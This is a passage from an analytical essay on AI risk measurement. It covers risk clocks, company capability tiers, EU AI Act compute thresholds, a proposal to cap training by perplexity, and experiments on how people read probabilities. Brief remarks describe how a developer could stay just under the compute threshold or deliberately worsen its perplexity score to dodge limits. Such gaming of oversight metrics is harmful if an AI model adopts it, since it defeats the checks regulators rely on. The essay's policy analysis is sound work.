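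If AI grades are similar, arguments about weights get too much attention. Recalculating the AI Safety Index with different weights hardly affected the leading companies, which supports this view. It would be more useful to have two separate panels grade the same evidence and publish how often they disagree. Even close agreement wouldn't show that better grades mean safer AI. Stelling and colleagues say that adopting better frameworks could substantially improve safety, but only on the assumption that good frameworks reduce risk.

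### Clocks

IMD, a business school in Switzerland, runs the *AI Safety Clock*, which reduces the world's risk from "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" to one clock setting. The term means AI systems that act without human oversight and could do great harm. IMD started the clock at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and moved it to 26 minutes that December, 24 in February 2025, 20 in September 2025 and 18 in March 2026.

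IMD sets its clock using expert judgement and a proprietary dashboard that follows over 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. It considers how sophisticated AI is, how independently it works, how far it can act on the physical world and what regulators are doing. But it publishes no formula or weights, and no numerical scores for these factors. A table by IMD (2025) describes the independence of AI as "Early signs of agents" in September 2024 and "Enterprise-scale deployment of agents" a year later. These descriptions show a real change, but readers can't work out from them why the clock moved nine minutes that year rather than four or fifteen.

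The explanation for the latest move has the same problem. IMD (2026) cites four major model releases in 25 days, the spread of AI agents and humanoid robots, and American pressure on AI companies to remove safeguards from military systems. It also mentions that the European Union had begun enforcing its AI law, which presumably should have moved the hand back a little. The article doesn't say how large any of these effects were. It also discusses job cuts and the risk automation poses to women's jobs, which have little to do with AI escaping control.

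A minute on this clock has no defined size and doesn't represent a length of time, a probability or a number of deaths. IMD says the clock doesn't predict dates, though the hand moved 11 minutes in 18 months, and extending that trend would put midnight around September 2028. Midnight is also vague. IMD has described it as the point where uncontrolled AI "could inflict significant harm", and elsewhere as the moment when AI could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned. AI could reach the first point years before the second.

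IMD calls most experts' predictions speculative opinions and its own approach "more rigorous". The dashboard may well collect news thoroughly, but without a published rule for turning news into minutes, outsiders can't check the result. A p(doom) of 10% is just as subjective, but unlike "18 minutes", it implies which bets the person should accept.

The model for this device is the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that scientists from the American atomic bomb project founded in 1945. Midnight on the clock stands for the destruction of civilisation. The scientists set the clock at seven minutes to midnight in 1947, and the magazine's Science and Security Board reviews it every year. *Only 85 seconds from "extinction"* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the board chose 85 seconds in January 2026, the closest to midnight the clock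 has ever been.

The setting originally concerned nuclear war, but the board now also considers climate change, pandemics and disruptive technologies, including AI. Readers therefore can't tell from the 85 seconds how much of the danger comes from AI, or whether AI alone would have moved the hand. The wider scope also makes it hard to compare 2026 with 1947. Neither clock has a scale, so the drop from 420 seconds to 85 doesn't mean that the danger is five times as great. Comparing the two clocks makes even less sense, because they also define midnight differently.

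The Doomsday Clock has moved in both directions. The board set it back to 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, as the Cold War ended, so readers can see that good news counts. IMD has moved its clock four times, always forward. That may be right while AI is progressing very rapidly, but the moves so far don't show what would make IMD turn the clock back.

Defenders can reply that a clock is meant to attract attention, so complaints about its units miss the point. IMD calls its clock a "metaphorical risk gauge" and a signal of trends, and wants to reach people who will never read a technical report. Daniel Holz, a physicist who works with the *Bulletin*, makes a similar case for talking about the danger. Phoenix reports that when Holz was asked about researchers who put the chance of extinction from AI at about 10%, he was glad the world could finally discuss such risks. The article adds that governments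 negotiated arms control treaties only after people had openly acknowledged the nuclear danger.

This is a good defence of the Doomsday Clock, whose board openly decides the setting by discussion. Even the European Commission handbook, a guide to careful measurement, says that people must treat composite indicators as a way to start discussion and stimulate public interest. The defence fits IMD's clock less well. If the setting is just a metaphor, the 3,470 news feeds only make it look precise, which will lead some readers to mistake it for a measurement.

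## Risk tiers and capability thresholds

A policy or law attaches a required response to a risk tier. When OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity, for example, under its own rules it can't release the model without adequate safeguards. By contrast, nobody is obliged to do anything when IMD moves its clock to 18 minutes to midnight. A probability of 10% doesn't require a response either, so two people can agree on it and still disagree about what to do.

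The line between one tier and the next is usually a **capability threshold**, a level of AI ability or resource use at which a policy or law requires a response. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies that twelve AI developers had published at the time and lists capability thresholds as one of the common elements.

### Company tiers

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two main tiers. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before deploying it. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

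Each area of risk has its own definitions. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. Somebody still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

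The same label can require different precautions in different areas. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, a High rating for biology requires tighter security and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse, while a High rating for AI self-improvement requires only the tighter security.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter than its current one. It set out "AI Safety Levels", packages of protections that the company promised to have ready before its models reached matching levels of ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't do this. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and rules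 for regular risk reports. The safety levels now appear in an appendix. The policy still includes thresholds, but the company says of its more demanding recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without extra protections. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies protections before a model reaches a critical level, so reaching that level should change less than under an all-or-nothing rule. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, calls the update an improvement but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

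### Tiers in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which takes effect in stages, contains two separate systems. One sorts uses of AI by risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated parts of life. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit, but their providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes few specific duties on most other uses, such as spam filters.

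The other system covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding this threshold, and the European Commission can add models below it.

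A small change in training can trigger all these duties. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it takes 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over it. The extra 6% of text would hardly change what the model can do, so a company could avoid the duties by stopping at 16 trillion.

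The compute threshold's one large advantage is that developers know roughly how much computation they will use before they start training, when they can't yet know exactly what the model will be able to do.

### What bands leave out

The standard criticism of risk bands comes from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A **risk matrix** is a table that combines a band for how likely a hazard is and a band for how severe it would be into a single rating. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. It can give the same rating to hazards of very different size, or rate the smaller of two hazards higher.

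Suppose a government sets two thresholds for hazards: a 50% chance of occurring and a loss of £50 billion. It rates hazards Low if they are below both, Medium if they are above one, and High if they are above both.

| Hazard | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | £5bn | £3.5bn | Medium |
| B | 60% | £15bn | £9bn | Medium |
| C | 40% | £35bn | £14bn | Low |
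| D | 35% | £40bn | £14bn | Low |
| E | 15% | £60bn | £9bn | Medium |
| F | 5% | £70bn | £3.5bn | Medium |

Both hazards rated Low have a larger expected loss than every hazard rated Medium. An official who dealt with the Medium hazards first would do worse than one who picked at random. This happens because the more likely hazards in the table are milder. Cox identified this as the situation in which a matrix can be "worse than useless". AI risks probably follow the same pattern, since small accidents should be much more common than large disasters.

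Adding more bands to a risk matrix helps only up to a point. Cox proved that every hazard in the top band can be larger than every hazard in the bottom band only if no top-band cell shares a side with a bottom-band cell. Expected loss rises along any shared side, so a hazard just inside the bottom-band cell at the high end would be larger than one just inside the top-band cell at the low end. A middle band is needed to separate the two, but hazards in that band can still overlap in size with those on either side.

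Company tiers rate what a model can do and, unlike risk matrices, leave out how likely anyone is to do harm with it. A Critical model that fifty vetted security experts use under close supervision could easily have a smaller expected loss than a High model open to a billion people. OpenAI sensibly makes a separate estimate of how likely severe harm is with its safeguards in place, so the label alone doesn't measure how much risk a model poses.

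### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling, so the threshold can be met before the doubling happens.

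Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less confident in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR saw the private version and calculated that one of the indicators in it implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

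A factor of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold of two, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results, and estimated that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. "Less than two" was therefore a poor summary even if true, and METR preferred "roughly two".

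An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmark scores can usually put models in order but can't show how much better one is than another. If a ten-point gain near the top of the index takes more real progress than one lower down, scores could rise at a steady rate while progress accelerated. A threshold of "twice as fast" therefore depends on the points being equal in size, while a threshold such as "can replace the research staff" does not.

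Anthropic then published two apparently contradictory assessments. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it announced in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

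A good reason to let a company act on expectations is that benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, which may be too late for a safety decision. In its original October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check past data. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models.

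It is also unclear how much the ruling requires. The policy describes plans to record critical AI development work, look for security threats from staff and AI systems, and test alignment more thoroughly, but Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" after meeting the threshold. A threshold loses much of its advantage over a probability if a company has to work out what the threshold means after crossing it.

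### "Shown", "expected" and "not ruled out"

After testing Astra, then an unreleased model, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical abilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had not shown that Astra met the definition, but it tightened security, monitored the model's use of software tools for risky actions, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

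A company can assign a risk tier for three different reasons. It may have seen a model do something dangerous, it may expect a future model to do it, or it may be unable to rule out that a model can do it. Suppose three companies each announce a Critical model, each for a different one of these reasons, and the chances that the models have the dangerous ability are 99%, 70% and 10% respectively. Someone who sees only the label would treat the three announcements as equally strong evidence.

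The low standard of proof can still be the right one. The formula for the best planning date, E / (E + L), applies here too. L is now the loss from leaving out safeguards that the model needs, and E is the loss from imposing safeguards that it doesn't need. The company should apply the tier if the probability that the model has the dangerous ability is above E / (E + L). If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is 5%. Most of the models the company labels Critical might then lack the ability, and the policy would still be a good one. The public could easily think the company was exaggerating the danger unless it announced its standard of proof.

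Anthropic's decisions about biology could also mislead people in another way. In September 2026, the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, according to the model's system card. In November, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for such weapons. Someone who read only the two headlines would conclude that the newer model was less dangerous.

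But the rulings were about different thresholds. Opus 5.5 reached the lower one, for help with weapons that already exist, while Mythos 5.2 stayed below the higher one, for help with novel weapons. A model can be far above the lower threshold and still below the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with the ruling on Mythos 5.2, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. According to the August risk report, the higher threshold had also changed during the year, so even two rulings on "novel weapons" might not be comparable.

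### The proposal to pace AI by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers across the industry agree on "common limits" and not cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes basing the limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*.

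**Perplexity** measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. Each prediction gets the log penalty described earlier for forecasters, −ln(x), where x is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is the model's loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. The middle column below converts Pachocki's figures into a typical (geometric mean) probability, assuming he used natural logarithms.

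| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | further "transformative capabilities" |

Only seven percentage points, from 40% to 47%, separate GPT-4 from a model that could do original mathematics. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear at 0.7, and Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which ones would appear at any of the earlier levels either. Developers could therefore agree on an exact limit without knowing which abilities it would rule out.

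Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but described three drawbacks. The most serious is that pretraining loss does not reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3 (*OpenAI proposes an AI "speed limit" sign, Anthropic responds*, Phoenix [凤凰网], 2026).

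OpenAI's figures support Kaplan here. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, so a perplexity limit would have missed it.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Third, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from its developers' intentions. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warns companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Progress might then jump as soon as the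 limit rose.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tried to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. Downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, even a perfectly enforced limit would slow progress by only about half. Ivanov isn't sure that it does. The effect could well be smaller, because a limit would give companies a reason to move their best researchers to reinforcement learning.

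Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 910. If one company's method splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's loss is 0.91. If the other's splits it into 1,300, its model's loss is 0.70, and that model appears to have reached the level at which Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would constrain Anthropic first. Developers could easily correct for this by dividing the penalty by the number of characters instead, and several defenders of the proposal replied that they would expect such an adjustment.

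The proposal has advantages over a limit on computation such as the EU's. A METR employee, speaking personally, called perplexity a much better basis because a large part of the recent acceleration comes from getting more out of the same computing power. Davidmanheim also thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, unless a company sabotages its own score. However, a company near the limit would have a strong motive to do so. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

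Kaplan would add measures of a fully trained model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, as the dispute over 1.97 showed. With four measures in a rule, someone also has to decide whether crossing the threshold on one is enough or whether a good result on another can make up for it. Builders of composite indices face the same choice.

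### The case for tiers

The main argument for tiers is that they let a company commit itself before it knows what it will have to give up. Once it has trained an expensive model and a rival is about to release another, its staff will find reasons to think the risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards. This leaves developers with less to argue about under pressure.

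OpenAI's conduct in August supports this argument. It published its finding on Astra the day after reaching it and restricted its own researchers at once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and says the new security work brought "great cost and delays" to research, though a separate security incident contributed to both. A statement that Astra had a 10% chance of being dangerous would have triggered nothing under the company's rules. But the 2025 framework hadn't specified how OpenAI would respond to a Critical finding, so the company had to decide some of the details under the pressure that tiers are supposed to relieve.

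Clear thresholds also make a company easier to criticise. METR could challenge Anthropic over the difference between 1.97 and 2 only because Anthropic had written down a threshold of 2. If the policy had referred to "significant" acceleration, the company could have defended almost any decision.

Bands can also be defended in theory, because the information they discard doesn't always matter. In the earlier example, a safety programme that costs $1,000 per person and removes a hundredth of the risk is worth buying if the risk is above 1%. An official who has to make only that decision gains nothing from learning whether the risk is 2% or 5%, so a single threshold at 1% is enough. But if another programme is worthwhile only above 10%, knowing that the risk is above 1% doesn't settle whether to buy it. OpenAI's tiers are designed for decisions about OpenAI's safeguards, so a hospital or government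 that uses them for its own decisions has no reason to expect the thresholds to be in the right place.

The most serious weakness of company tiers is that the company can change them. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes were probably improvements, since a threshold that nobody can revise will soon be out of date. But a promise restrains a company much less if the company can rewrite it when keeping it becomes expensive. The EU's threshold is better protected because AI developers can't change it themselves, but it depends on a measure that doesn't account for gains in efficiency.

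## Experiments on how officials and the public respond

A p(doom) or a forecast date, unlike a risk tier, doesn't require anyone to act, so it can affect policy only by changing people's minds. No published trial appears to have given officials a p(doom) figure and measured their responses. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have studied political elites less often than the public or AI experts.

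The most relevant experiments used other forecasts, such as the chance that a hostage rescue will succeed or the year AI will take people's jobs.

### Officials who read probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify these figures well enough for governments to act on them. A separate worry is that officials will trust a number too much simply because it is a number. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, call this the "illusions of rigor" argument, and it is common in intelligence work. Mark Lowenthal warns in a leading textbook that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist", and American analysts left numbers out of a 2007 estimate on Iraq because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

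Friedman and colleagues turned the worry into three predictions. They predicted that numbers, compared with words, would make people more supportive of risky action, strengthen their reactions to good and bad odds, and make them less willing to wait for more information.

To test these predictions, they recruited 407 national security officials at two American military colleges and 3,017 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Most of the officials were American officers around the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. Over 95% of the officials they approached took part, so non-response is much less of a problem than in the surveys of AI researchers.

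Participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. They were randomly assigned to see the chances in words or in percentages. In one version of the rescue, analysts thought it "likely" (65%) that the hostages were in a certain compound, and "very likely" (80%) that soldiers could then bring them out alive. There was an "even chance" (50%) that the enemy would kill or wound soldiers. Other versions gave better or worse odds. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the mission and for waiting for more information.

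The table shows how much percentages changed support for the mission, compared with words.

| Participants | All scenarios | Hostage rescue with middling odds |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials at the National War College | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.92 |
| 199 officials at Air University | not tested | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people online | −0.45 | −0.98 |

All three predictions failed. The War College result has a margin of error from about −0.4 to +0.2, so numbers made those officials only slightly keener on action, if at all. At Air University, support for the rescue fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11, each a change of about half a standard deviation.

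This is good evidence that numbers don't push officials into rash action. It is weaker evidence that numbers make officials more cautious in general, because most of the effect among officials comes from a single scenario. The War College officials' support for the drone strike and the aid plan rose in some versions and fell in others, and none of the changes was significant.

The choice of percentages may also explain part of the drop. Friedman and colleagues translated "unlikely" as 35% when describing the chance that the rescue would harm civilians. A review they cite elsewhere in the paper found that people use "unlikely" to mean 16%. People who read the percentages may therefore have thought harm to civilians was about twice as likely as people who read the words did. If so, the drop is weak evidence of how people respond to numbers in general.

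Another possibility is that percentages let people do arithmetic. People can multiply 65% by 80% to get the rescue's 52% chance of working, but they can't easily multiply "likely" by "very likely". That would be an advantage of numbers. Friedman and colleagues couldn't tell whether people had thought more carefully about the risk or just disliked basing a decision on numbers. People given percentages were no less confident in their choices, so confusion is an unlikely explanation.

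The finding applies only partly to p(doom). Every participant read that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, but headlines about p(doom) often leave out such warnings. It is also unclear what caution would mean for AI. An official who became warier of risky action after reading "10%" might oppose releasing a powerful model or oppose an expensive ban on it.

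### Officials who produce probabilities

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the War College officials and another 1,561 people online to estimate 35 probabilities, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. They answered either in percentages or with one of seven phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain".

Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse, on average, than officials who used words. Among online participants, the gap was 11%. Scoring the words required converting them to numbers, and other reasonable conversions put the officials' gap between 6% and 11%. Officials who used percentages seem to have done worse because they were too certain. Their percentages were 26 points away from 50% on average, compared with 19 points for the words. Most of the gap came from the least accurate people, and there was no significant difference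 among people who scored better than the median.

On this evidence, a number is more likely to give false confidence to the person who writes it down than to the official who reads it. But an official who reads the number cautiously may still receive a worse estimate.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) later analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials had taken similar surveys at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023.

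| Officials' answer | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| "Remote" | 12% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |

Even when officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question, and 96% would have scored better by making every answer less certain.

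Friedman concludes that officials are overconfident whether they use words or numbers, which suggests that numbers worsen the problem but don't create it. Words seem to do better than numbers at the bottom of the scale, though. Officials who answered 10% were wrong three times as often as they expected, while those who said "remote" were about right if the word covers anything from 0% to 14%, as it does when the seven phrases divide the scale evenly.

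A little training made officials' estimates more accurate. At the start of the survey, 689 officials spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not read this. An improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation is impressive for two minutes of reading, but the trained group would still have done better by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

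Overconfidence probably extends to estimates of AI risk, because it appeared in all 19 groups of officials and was, if anything, worse for forecasts than for facts. Friedman advises officials to treat an outcome they think unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%. This advice suits surveys in which many unlikely-sounding statements turn out to be true, but it extends less easily to AI risk. An official who assigned 40% to each of three independent ways for civilisation to end this century would put the chance of at least one of them at 78%.

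Friedman also found a bias towards believing whatever statement the question contains. Some officials estimated the chance that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average total was 110%.

Surveys about AI usually ask for the probability that it causes a catastrophe, so they may have the same problem. If this wording added five percentage points to a typical answer, it would matter little for an estimate of 60% but could account for all of the AI researchers' median of 5%. The bias may well be smaller near zero. Survey designers could easily test for it by asking half the respondents how likely it is that no such catastrophe happens.

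### Dates for job losses

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how people respond to a forecast's date rather than a probability. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read none. Each forecast described experts who expected machines to replace workers from software engineers to nurses, according to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), from Menon's university. They ran the survey in March 2024, so the earliest date was less than three years away.

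Forecasts with earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs. Nor did they increase support for retraining programmes, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were somewhat more worried than the group that read none, but their views on policy were about the same.

Taken separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job losses. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a forecast of disruption within a few years. But a significant effect for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 are not enough to conclude that the two dates had different effects. With only about 600 people in each group, the contrast could be due to chance. UC Merced reports that earlier dates made people "slightly more anxious", but according to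 the published abstract, they generally did not.

The experiment gives reason to doubt that an early timeline median will create public support for regulation. Menon and Zhang note that research on other risks has also found that making a danger feel close doesn't necessarily make people support policies against it. But losing a job is very different from extinction, and Americans who doubted a 2026 date in early 2024 might react differently after the past two years of progress.

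### The Harvard event

Hearing an hour of argument seems to change people's minds more than being given a date does. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Nate Soares's event at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

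| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of catastrophe | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| "Very" or "completely" confident in their answer | 17% | 28% |
| Strongly agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 73% | 85% |

The median rose three times as much as the mean. People chose from seven bands, and the medians in the table are the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% bands, so the middle answer had to move up only one band to raise the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same probability each time, 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs.

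The survey's respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already agreed to some degree that the risk should be a global priority. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Because so many respondents already agreed, the survey can't show much about whether such a talk wins over opponents.

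The before-and-after design had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from social pressure or the effect of answering the same question twice. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. Kestin and Soares asked only after the event how familiar people had been with the subject, so the talk could have changed how people remembered their earlier knowledge. This weakens the finding that newcomers changed their answers most. There was no later survey to show whether the change lasted.

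Critics have worried that talk of extinction could make people care less about harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people that found no such effect. The experiments tested stories about the danger, not probabilities, so they don't show whether adding a p(doom) to the story would matter.

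### Words for probabilities

Officials who find a percentage too exact often use words instead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, officially defines such words. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, and "unlikely" means a chance below 33%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues used 25 samples of people in 24 countries to test whether the public reads the words that way.

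For *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), almost 11,000 people read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each one expressed. In every sample, their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They gave "very likely" too low a probability and "very unlikely" too high a one.

One randomly chosen group could look up the definitions of terms such as "very likely" in a table, while another saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". When the numbers were in the sentence, people's answers were closer to the official meanings, they distinguished the terms more clearly, and speakers of different languages agreed more. The European food safety authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that a separate table helps only slightly.

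Budescu also wants the IPCC to change its definitions to match ordinary usage. In British and Australian samples, only 26% of people's answers fell within the official ranges, but about 40% fell within ranges based on how Americans use the words. The change would make reports easier to understand. But the public's "very unlikely" covers a wider range than the IPCC's, so the new scale would distinguish less well between small probabilities, which matter most for catastrophes.

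Verma, Howgego and Padma reported in 2014 that N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no need for change. He argued that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had raised a serious objection. But a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% has no reason to object, because the sentence still makes sense. Asking those policymakers what number they attached to each term would have been a better test of whether they understood it.

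Organisations also define the same words differently. In the US intelligence guidelines that Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested in *Verbal probabilities*, "very unlikely" covers 5–20%, which includes a 15% chance of catastrophe. The IPCC would call that chance "unlikely". "Likely" starts at 66% for the IPCC and at 60% for NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

These problems probably carry over to AI, because they come from how people understand words and don't depend on how well anyone understands the hazard. They may be worse for very small risks. In the health studies reviewed in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people took "rare" to mean about 10% on average. If an official called an AI catastrophe "rare" and meant one in a thousand, people could think the risk was a hundred times higher than the official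 meant.

The way a risk is written can affect how people respond to it. Pighin and colleagues (2023) studied the tendency for a risk of "1 in 20" to seem greater than one of "5 in 100". This tendency led some people to choose an option that was worse on average, but it disappeared when the difference between the options was larger. So "one in ten" might sound worse than "ten in a hundred", but the wording probably matters less when one option is clearly better.

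### Ranges and trust

People who publish a single figure sometimes fear that adding a range will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Participants read news-style reports on subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some reports gave only a figure, some added a range, and others added a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

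The table combines the results of all four experiments. Each entry is the change in trust compared with a figure alone, in standard deviations.

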